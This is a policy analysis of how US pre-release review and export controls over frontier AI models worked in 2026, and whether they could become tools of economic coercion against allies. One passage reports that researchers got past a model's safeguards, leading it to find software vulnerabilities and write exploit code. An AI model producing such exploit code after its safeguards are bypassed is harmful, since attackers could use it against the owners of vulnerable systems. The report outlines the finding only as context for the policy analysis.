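# Could government safety review of frontier AI models become a tool of economic coercion?

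## Pre-release review, export controls and the meaning of economic coercion

Governments have begun to test the most capable artificial intelligence models before their public release, and in some cases to decide who may use them afterwards. These frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Officials cite safety and security, since a model that can find flaws in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and criminals. But a government that can withhold a model can also bargain over access to it, and another government whose companies depend on the model might offer a lower tariff or a defence commitment in return. Whether such bargaining happens, or is likely to, was a fairly abstract question until 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off every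 foreign national from its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. By then allied governments had learned that their companies could lose access to a frontier model overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, links this lesson to Europe's growing wish for its own models.

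### What a reviewer does

In a pre-release review, a government examines a model before the public can use it. In the United States much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body. In Britain the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it by voluntary agreement with developers. Developers give testers access to the model, and the testers try to find out how it could be misused. They often need a version without its usual safeguards, because they cannot tell whether a model could write malware if it refuses to. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from CAISI's parent agency, developers frequently supply such versions, and experts from other parts of government may join the tests. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that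 remained unreleased. The new agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, which date from 2024 according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

Testers generally look for the kinds of danger that Britain's AI Security Institute lists: cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and systems that act autonomously. Much of this depends on how far a model lowers the barrier for someone who wants to cause harm, a question the institute posed early on, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Test scores can't settle how much lowering is too much. Someone has to decide that, usually not the testers, who report what they find. In Britain, the findings go back to the developer, which uses them to strengthen its safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier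 AI Trends Report factsheet*.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a further channel, aimed at hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which are organisations that can use it before the general public. The scheme is formally voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme is weak because a major developer can decline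 to take part.

### Four powers over a model

People use "review" for government powers that have quite different effects abroad. A government may be able to see a model, delay its release, block its release, or choose who can use it.

A government's early access to a model does not directly harm third countries. It may harm them indirectly, because officials who test a system that finds software flaws also learn of those flaws early, including flaws in other countries' software. But nobody abroad loses a service during testing unless the government holds up the release until testing ends, in which case it is delaying the model as well as examining it.

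Delaying a model's release does harm, particularly when the model would help hospitals or power companies find security flaws in their own systems. But a delay or complete block that applies to everyone is a rather poor bargaining tool, because the reviewing government's own companies go without the model too. Blocking also works only on models that the developer keeps on its own servers. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the government can't recall it.

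The power to choose who uses a model is just as useless against open-weight models, but it suits a government that wants concessions much better, because its own companies don't have to wait. Officials can admit domestic companies at once and foreign ones later, or one ally and not another. Executive Order 14409 leaves room for this because it provides for developers and officials to select trusted partners together. On 26 June, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations before everyone else. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

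Clearance power here means the power to delay or block a model's release and to choose its users. A government can have a lot of insight into models and very little clearance power, or the reverse, and it can hold either kind of power openly or secretly. RUSI's analysis contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's published legal powers to evaluate models.

### Export controls and deemed exports

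The June executive order ruled out licensing, but the Commerce Department shut down two models ten days later using a different body of law, export controls. An export control requires a government licence before a good, technology or service reaches foreigners. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American system for items with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

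BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled chip design at a desk in San Francisco, the law treats the employer as having exported it to Canada, and the employer may have needed a licence. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or people with protected status. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, research laboratories and biochemical firms among the typical users of these licences.

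A hosted model does not fit this scheme well. Its weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the developer's servers while customers send questions and receive answers over the internet. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. Someone chatting with a model sees neither its weights nor its source code. BIS also long took the view, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Companies have widely relied on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend the controls to remote access, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reported,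 which suggests that many members thought the controls did not already cover it.

There are still ways to get from a rule about foreign nationals to a model on a server. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three things that such an order might control:

- The weights. This is the cleanest legal fit, but since the weights never leave the building, an order over them would affect the developer's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.
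- Dangerous outputs. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify.
- Any use of the running model, whatever the user asks of it.

In June the Commerce Department adopted the broadest of these readings and treated access itself as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch".

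The department could also act quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, in which officials privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The June letter was broader, covering every foreign national.

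This became a shutdown for Americans too because a company that must exclude all foreigners immediately, but cannot tell who they are, has to exclude everybody. Customers open a cloud service account by giving an email address and filling in a form that does not ask for nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that anyone can also disguise their location with a commercial VPN.

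The period after the shutdown matters more for bargaining, because a licence requirement lets officials approve one applicant and refuse the next. If they do this by private letter, they need not tell the public why.

### What counts as economic coercion

The most carefully drafted legal definition of economic coercion comes from the European Union, a likely target. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the EU retaliate against countries that use trade to influence its policies. Under Article 2(1), economic coercion exists when a non-EU country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, thereby "interfering in the legitimate sovereign choices of the Union or a Member State".

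Under the regulation, a "measure" can be an omission, so a government that fails to act on a clearance request can still fall within the definition. Conduct counts if international law attributes it to the state, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) extend this to people who act on a state's instructions. A developer that withholds a model from European customers because officials told it to would probably be covered, even if the review is voluntary in name. A credible threat is enough. The demand must concern something the target is free to decide for itself, so asking a government to keep a treaty it has signed would not qualify.

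Article 2(2) then lists what the EU's institutions must weigh: how severe the measure is, whether it belongs to a pattern, how far it intrudes on sovereignty, whether the country imposing it has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and whether that country first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The EU wrote these rules to protect itself, and an American trade official would probably draw the lines elsewhere. But the core idea applies to any two countries: one government threatens or imposes an economic loss to change a policy that the other is entitled to decide for itself.

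Many measures hurt foreigners without being economic coercion. If officials keep a model from everyone because testers got it to write working attack code, customers in Japan and Germany are harmed, but nobody has demanded anything of their governments. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the June order may have been a legitimate response to a cybersecurity concern or a misguided one, but that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. However, a legitimate concern is only one of the five factors in Article 2(2), so a real danger does not automatically excuse whatever demand a government attaches to it.

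Protectionism differs from economic coercion. A government might let its own companies use a model three months before their foreign rivals to give them a head start. Foreign governments would have good reason to complain, but they would not have to change any policy. Pressure on a developer does not meet the definition either. RUSI's analysis refers to Washington's readiness to use "economic coercion domestically" against AI companies, which may be a fair description of how it treated Anthropic, but a company has no sovereign choices to interfere with.

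Ordinary exchange is the hardest thing to distinguish from coercion. Governments constantly make agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another, a practice called issue linkage, and nobody calls it coercion when one country opens its market to beef in return for another opening its market to cars. The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is that refusing a threat leaves a government worse off than it would otherwise have been. If a developer would have sold its model to Korean banks next month, and its government holds up the sale until Seoul agrees to something, that is a threat. If the same government offers Seoul's cyber agency a look at an unreleased model that no foreigner would normally see, in return for military cooperation, that is an offer, because Seoul can refuse and lose nothing it had.

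What "normally" happens can change. While developers sell to the whole world on release day, a restriction on foreigners is clearly a loss to them. But after a few years in which foreigners routinely wait for permission, officials could present each permission as a favour, and the same demand made in return would look like trade instead of coercion.

### A test for particular cases

Three questions make these distinctions usable on actual episodes:

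1. Did the reviewing government ask another government, and not just a company, for something?
2. Was the demand unrelated to the risk under review?
3. Did clearance depend on compliance?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, a government has used safety review as a tool of economic coercion, even if its threat did not make the other government give in.

The second question is narrower than anything in the EU regulation, which could treat a demand as coercive even if it had some bearing on safety. It is narrow because safety reviewers have to be able to set conditions, including conditions for other governments, and a test that condemned all of them would be useless. A demand is unrelated if meeting it would not change the risk under review. Some demands will be borderline. For example, a reviewing government might ask an ally to tighten its own controls on chip sales to China before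 the ally's companies get a model. Tighter controls would do very little to stop Chinese intelligence services from getting the model through those companies, but they might do something about the risk that China will copy the model and run it at scale.

The third question is the hardest to answer from outside, because officials rarely write such conditions down. Observers have to look for indirect evidence, such as a clearance that follows a trade concession when neither the model nor its safeguards have changed, or different decisions for two countries with equally good security but different trade policies. This requires knowing what the standard was. In October 2026 the American framework for reviewing covered models was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

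Two invented cases show how the questions work. In the first, testers in country A find that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations, and A's government delays the general release. It tells country B's government that B's electricity companies may have the model early to check their own systems, once B's cyber agency has vetted the staff who will use it and agreed to report any misuse. The answer to the first and third questions is yes, because A has asked another government for something and clearance depends on the response. But this is safety policy, even if B's officials find it humiliating, because vetting and reporting reduce the danger that the testers found.

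The second case starts with the same model, the same finding and the same delay. After six weeks the developer fixes the problem and A's testers confirm the fix. A clears the model for its own companies and for most of its allies. B's companies are still waiting, and when B's trade minister asks why, A's negotiators reply that A will process the paperwork once B repeals its tax on digital services. Repealing the tax would not make a power station more secure. The answer to all three questions is yes, even though the original danger was real. If A's negotiators had only complained about the tax that week, without mentioning the paperwork, the third question would have no clear answer, and B would suspect a link that it could not prove.

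## How the United States used its powers over model releases in 2026

Between May and October 2026, the US government moved from testing models by agreement to deciding, in practice, which organisations could use some of them. It acted partly by legal order and partly by request. The letters, company statements and news reports that document these steps do not show officials asking another government for a trade, tax, tariff or defence concession in return for access to a model. However, much of the record is private, and several of the steps gave officials the kind of discretion they would need to make such a bargain.

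### Testing agreements and an executive order

In April, Anthropic shared its Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions and warned that it was too good at finding security flaws to distribute widely. By early June, about 200 firms had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic chose the members itself.

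On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and one of their aims goes beyond safety: keeping the government informed about "the state of international AI competition". But they cover testing, shared information and voluntary improvements, and NIST mentioned no power to hold back a model that does badly.

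President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, weeks late. Officials had been fighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the review should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. On paper, the officials who wanted a voluntary review prevailed, since developers may decline to offer early access and Trump ruled out a licensing requirement. His stated reasons, in the Federal Register text, were mostly defensive: to protect government systems, to get AI security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. He also wrote of enhancing "our global AI dominance", a phrase foreign officials probably noticed.

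The order's denial of licensing covers only the section that sets up the voluntary scheme, and a later section preserves the authority agencies already hold by law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, calls the export controls that followed a "stark contradiction" of the order. That is fair to the order's spirit, but in its wording Trump promised only that the new scheme would not become a licensing system, and the Commerce Department kept its existing powers over exports.

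The order also has no rule on whether foreign governments and companies can be trusted partners. Trusted partners are meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a letter from Lutnick that required a licence for any transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report.

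Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about those services, but they called it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on that concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

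A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence cut off hospitals in Toronto and banks in Tokyo. That mismatch is a reason to suspect the government's motives, but it is poor evidence of bargaining. A government that wants concessions from its allies has to tell them what it wants, and nobody has reported that Lutnick or anyone else did.

Accounts of the likely trigger come from Anthropic and from press reporting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Axios' *Commerce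 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported a different account from administration officials, who said that Amazon raised the alarm and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements can be true, since very strong safeguards can still be inadequate for a model that could do this much damage. But if the testers thought well of the original safeguards, someone above them must have decided that the remaining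 risk was too high, and that person's reasoning is not public.

Kessler also confirmed that the letter had gone out without an interagency review. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter. Commerce alone could therefore cut off every allied user of a frontier model without the agreement of the State Department, whose diplomats would have to explain the decision.

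Press reports point to two other possible motives. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials were worried about Glasswing partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. This is the only complaint in the June record about a particular foreign partner, and it directly concerns the risk that a rival might get hold of the model. The other possible motive is a grudge. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. If officials were punishing Anthropic, they abused their powers, but to pressure a company rather than a government.

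### Access for a list, then for the public

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Semafor, the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place but did not describe them. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged.

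The second letter matters more than the first for bargaining. On 12 June everyone lost access to the models, including Americans. From 26 June American organisations could use Mythos 5 while foreign ones waited, and one official could add or remove names by private letter. This arrangement would give the United States a strong position in trade negotiations with allies such as Germany or Japan. European and other allied officials told Semafor that they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, but Semafor did not report that anyone had asked them for anything in return for access.

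Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. He gave as his grounds three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed from a letter that Reuters had seen:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before others find them;
- to work with the government on release protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

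Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. These measures were all related to security. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that the new filter also stopped more harmless coding requests, and that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers had already complained publicly that the ban was hindering defensive work.

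Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for the approved US organisations. Although no licence requirement remained, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. In early July the European Commission was still hoping to obtain the model through Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Foreign access to the stronger model now depended on informal coordination, which leaves even less of a written record than a private letter.

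### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI went through something similar without any legal order. By 25 June, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios, which reported the request, called it the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

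OpenAI complied the next day and opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including "global partners". On 8 July the administration gave a broad launch the "green light", according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress, and OpenAI released the model to the public a day later.

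The episode delayed a product by about two weeks, for most American customers as well as foreign ones, so it would have put little pressure on any particular country. But it showed that officials could control a release without citing a law. Commerce had just shut down the models of OpenAI's main rival, which must have made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse. That was probably not the only reason OpenAI complied, because it had already been working with officials on the release before the Anthropic order. Kessler made the threat to future developers explicit when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary route.

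In July the government reportedly extended its oversight from individual models to the standing lists of partners that get early access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, would need explicit government approval. One of CNBC's sources expected the White House to handle approvals through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. Trump had ordered such a clearinghouse on 2 June, but the order gave it no authority over who could use a model.

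A White House official denied the report's main point, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. But Lutnick wrote on X at the end of June that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although Fable 5 was then under a formal licence requirement and GPT-5.6 never was. The denial would be easier to believe if the administration had published its criteria for partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found companies confused about the programme and described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

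### The framework that nobody outside can read

Trump's order had set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. On 4 August, officials went over it in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). They planned to share the details only with participating companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, which makes sense because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers and attackers game it. That reason does not explain why the rules for choosing partners have to be secret.

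The secrecy matters particularly to allies. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and this was still unclear in mid-October. If a country's hospitals are waiting for a model, its foreign ministry therefore cannot check whether the hospitals failed to meet a standard or whether a standard exists.

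It is also unclear how the framework treats open-weight models. Axios' sources said that officials and companies had discussed them, but the sources did not give the outcome. An exemption would fit the administration's position at the time. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that in late July the administration was defending open-weight models while accusing the Chinese company Moonshot of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). An exemption would also leave foreign customers with an alternative that Washington could not switch off.

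### Britain's testers

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request had no published legal basis. A senior administration official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also justified the request by saying that the developers are American and that the White House had treated "every new frontier model" this way.

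Anthropic had already withheld its new Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, which was waiting for access by September. The company announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model while it coordinated with the government on wider access. In June, by contrast, it had said UK AISI was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It is not known whether American testers finished first that time, so the official may have been right that the policy was an old one.

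The security reason is plausible up to a point. If a model can find flaws in American government software, officials have some cause to fix them before another government, even a friendly one, learns of them. But keeping UK AISI out for long would leave a dangerous model less well tested. The request burdened Britain and had a mixed effect on safety, and no accompanying demand was reported.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the decision and that developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, called this a sign of a softer stance on international AI safety work but gave no reason for the change. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had told developers that they must report security incidents with their models, so the administration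 was not simply losing interest in safety.

The events of those seventeen days are compatible with a quiet British concession, but also with a British complaint, lobbying by the companies, or a decision by American testers that they did not need the head start. Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the story broke, and Washington then gave way without explaining what had changed. No report of the reversal mentions a concession, so there is little reason to favour that explanation over the others.

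### The three questions applied

The table applies the three questions from the previous section to each step. Where officials made a demand only of a company, the last two columns refer to that demand.

| Step | Did officials ask another government for something? | Was the demand unrelated to the risk? | Did clearance depend on compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, 5 May | No | No: access for testing | No |
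| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | No | No: early access for testing | Not formally |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | None reported | Unclear: Lutnick gave no reason | Yes |
| Mythos 5 for listed organisations, 26 June | None reported | No: safeguards and release protocols | Yes |
| Controls lifted, 30 June | None reported | No: security commitments | Yes, and Commerce can reimpose them |
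| GPT-5.6 preview and launch, 26 June to 9 July | None reported | No: testing and limited release | In practice, yes |
| Approval of partner lists, July | None reported | Unknown: no published criteria | Yes, according to CNBC's sources; the White House denies it |
| Framework, August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Request to withhold models from UK AISI, September | None reported | No: US testing first | Access waited for US testing |
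| Reversal, reported 11 October | None reported | No known demand | No known condition |

No step in the table has three yeses. The last column deserves the most attention, because by July officials were regularly making access depend on what a company did for them. They could already clear models conditionally, and had used that power to make demands that were, as far as anyone can tell, about security. To use it for economic coercion, they would need to direct a demand at a government and make it about something other than security.

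### Did officials ask any government for a concession?

US officials had good opportunities to demand concessions in exchange for access. Just after Lutnick cut off the other six Group of Seven members' citizens from both models, he was travelling with Trump to the group's summit in France. NATO leaders then met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, drawing on Politico, described Trump as arriving with unusual leverage because the United States decides which allies get the most advanced models. However, the article names no spending target, base or arms purchase that Trump tied to a model.

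The European Union came closest to saying publicly that it expected a demand from the United States. In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue, which was likely to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", which suggests the EU thought the United States might ask it to change its laws. But Regnier did not say that American officials had offered Mythos in return for a change in European law. Axios reported no such offer either, though it saw the restrictions as part of Trump's "transactional approach" to alliances.

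In the last full week of June, while Commerce still had controls on both models, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Lutnick lifted the controls days later. A clearance that follows a concession is the kind of indirect evidence the third question calls for, but Anthropic's new filter and new commitments could also explain this one. Fable 5 also came back worldwide, not only in countries that had joined, and the Europeans who had joined still did not have Mythos 5.

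Pax Silica also produced the nearest thing to open issue linkage in AI policy that year. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* on a draft American letter to the 35 countries that had signed up to Pax Silica or to a related statement on AI. Officials planned to warn them that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. The answer to the first question is yes, because this is a demand on governments about a choice that is theirs to make. The third element is missing, because nothing in the reported draft makes access to a model depend on whether a country complies. If officials added that condition, the second question would arise, and they could claim that a country inside a Chinese framework is more likely to let a model leak to China. That claim might hold for a country that had agreed to share technology with Beijing, but it would be hard to justify for one that had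 only signed a statement of principles.

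## The view that review will be used as a bargaining lever

No demand for a trade or defence concession became public in 2026, but governments' incentives give a strong reason to expect one. A government that controls something its partners badly want, and that wants several things from them, can often get more by negotiating over everything together than over each issue separately. Review puts a government in that position because officials can withhold a model without announcing a sanction and can usually give a security reason. Economists and political scientists worked out most of this argument decades before frontier models existed.

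### Why governments join separate issues

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, gave two reasons why a government might link issues. The first is power, where a country uses its veto in one area to get its way in others. This motive seemed to them to lie behind most of the well-publicised linkages of their time. The second is mutual gain, which is possible when each country wants something that the other can give up with little loss but would not give up for nothing.

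Clearance power is close to a veto, so the first reason plainly applies to it. The second is less obvious, but an example with numbers can show how it applies. Suppose country A is reviewing a model that country B's companies cannot yet use. Access would benefit B by 10 units and harm A by 1, perhaps because more users make a leak more likely. A also wants B to repeal a tax on digital services. Repeal would benefit A by 6 units and harm B by 4.

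| What happens | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A grants access and gets nothing back | −1 | +10 |
| B repeals the tax and gets nothing back | +6 | −4 |
| A grants access and B repeals the tax | +5 | +6 |

A has no reason to grant access, and B has no reason to repeal its tax, without getting something in return. If they trade one for the other, A gains 5 and B gains 6.

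A has reasons to ask for a policy concession instead of money. B's customers already pay the developer, and a government that sold clearances would struggle to present them as safety decisions. A concession can also be more efficient than cash, because A can gain more than B loses. Here B loses 4 and A gains 6. If B lost 8 from repealing the tax, A would do better to ask for some other favour. So B's dependence on the model isn't enough to make A demand a change of policy. The change must also be worth more to A than B loses by making it, and repealing a tax that falls mainly on A's companies and raises little money for B could well meet that condition.

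Linking issues can also prevent a deal. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines the effects of adding issues or parties to a negotiation. An extra issue can create a zone of possible agreement, a range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal, and it can give the stronger side a one-sided gain. But it can also shrink or destroy an existing zone. Suppose A's security officials were ready to let B's hospitals use the model once B had vetted the staff, but A's trade officials then demanded that B also repeal its digital tax. B values access at 10. Its finance minister could have repealed the tax quietly at a loss of 4, but doing so under open foreign pressure would infuriate voters and raise the loss to 11. B therefore rejects the package, and the hospitals go without a model that both governments wanted them to have.

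Even a successful link takes more work to negotiate. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that both of these early studies stressed the added transaction costs. A deal on models and taxes needs agreement from security testers, trade negotiators and finance ministries on both sides, and the model may be out of date in a few months.

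### When the other country already has access

Now suppose B's companies have used the model for a year, and A threatens to cut them off unless B repeals the tax. If B gives in, both countries end up where the voluntary deal would have left them, with A at 5 and B at 6. But B was at 10 before the threat, so it loses 4 and only keeps access it already had.

B has to weigh a certain loss of 4 against a possible loss of 10. If the probability that A carries out the threat is *p*, B loses an average of 10*p* by refusing, so it does better to comply when *p* is above 4/10, or 40%. The threshold is always the loss from conceding divided by the value of access. If B's banks and hospitals rely on the model so heavily that access is worth 40, the threshold falls to 10%, and B might repeal the tax in response to a threat it thinks A probably won't carry out. This is a good reason to expect more bargaining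 as models become more useful, although good substitutes would reduce what B stands to lose.

A threat can also benefit A when the concession makes the two countries poorer overall. If repeal were worth only 2 to A, B would still give up 4 to keep its access.

In *Economic Discrimination and Political Exchange* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Oye distinguished between exchange, extortion and explanation. In an exchange, a government offers to do something it would not otherwise do if the other side makes a concession. In extortion, it threatens to act against its own interest unless the other side makes a concession. In an explanation, it tells the other side what it is going to do anyway.

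Whether A's demand is extortion in Oye's sense depends on whether the developer's sales are counted. Without them, it is not quite extortion, because A would gain 1 by cutting B off. But if B's customers pay the developer 3, and A's government counts that as a national gain, B's access benefits A by 2 overall. That would explain why B had access in the first place. It would also mean that A has no reason to cut B off except to force the repeal, which would make the demand extortion.

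A well-known weakness of extortion is that the target may not believe a threat that would also harm the threatener, since carrying it out usually achieves nothing once the target has refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* mentions that carrying out a threat may instead do the threatener little harm, or may earn it a useful reputation. Both could apply to model access. A government that expects to review dozens of models has a reason to show that it will carry out its threats. In June the Commerce Department also accepted the loss of two leading American products for more than two weeks, though for a stated security reason.

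Review also makes the threat easier to carry out. Ordinary sanctions require officials to do something visible, such as publish a tariff or freeze an account. When foreigners need clearance for a new model, officials can carry out a threat just by withholding approval. Developers release new models every few months, so a country that has the current one will soon be waiting for the next. This is probably the best argument that clearance would be a more tempting lever than older kinds of sanction.

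### Is it a threat or an offer?

Every trade negotiation involves some pressure, because either side can walk away. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* points out that the default outcome determines whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. With model access, the two governments may well disagree about what the default is.

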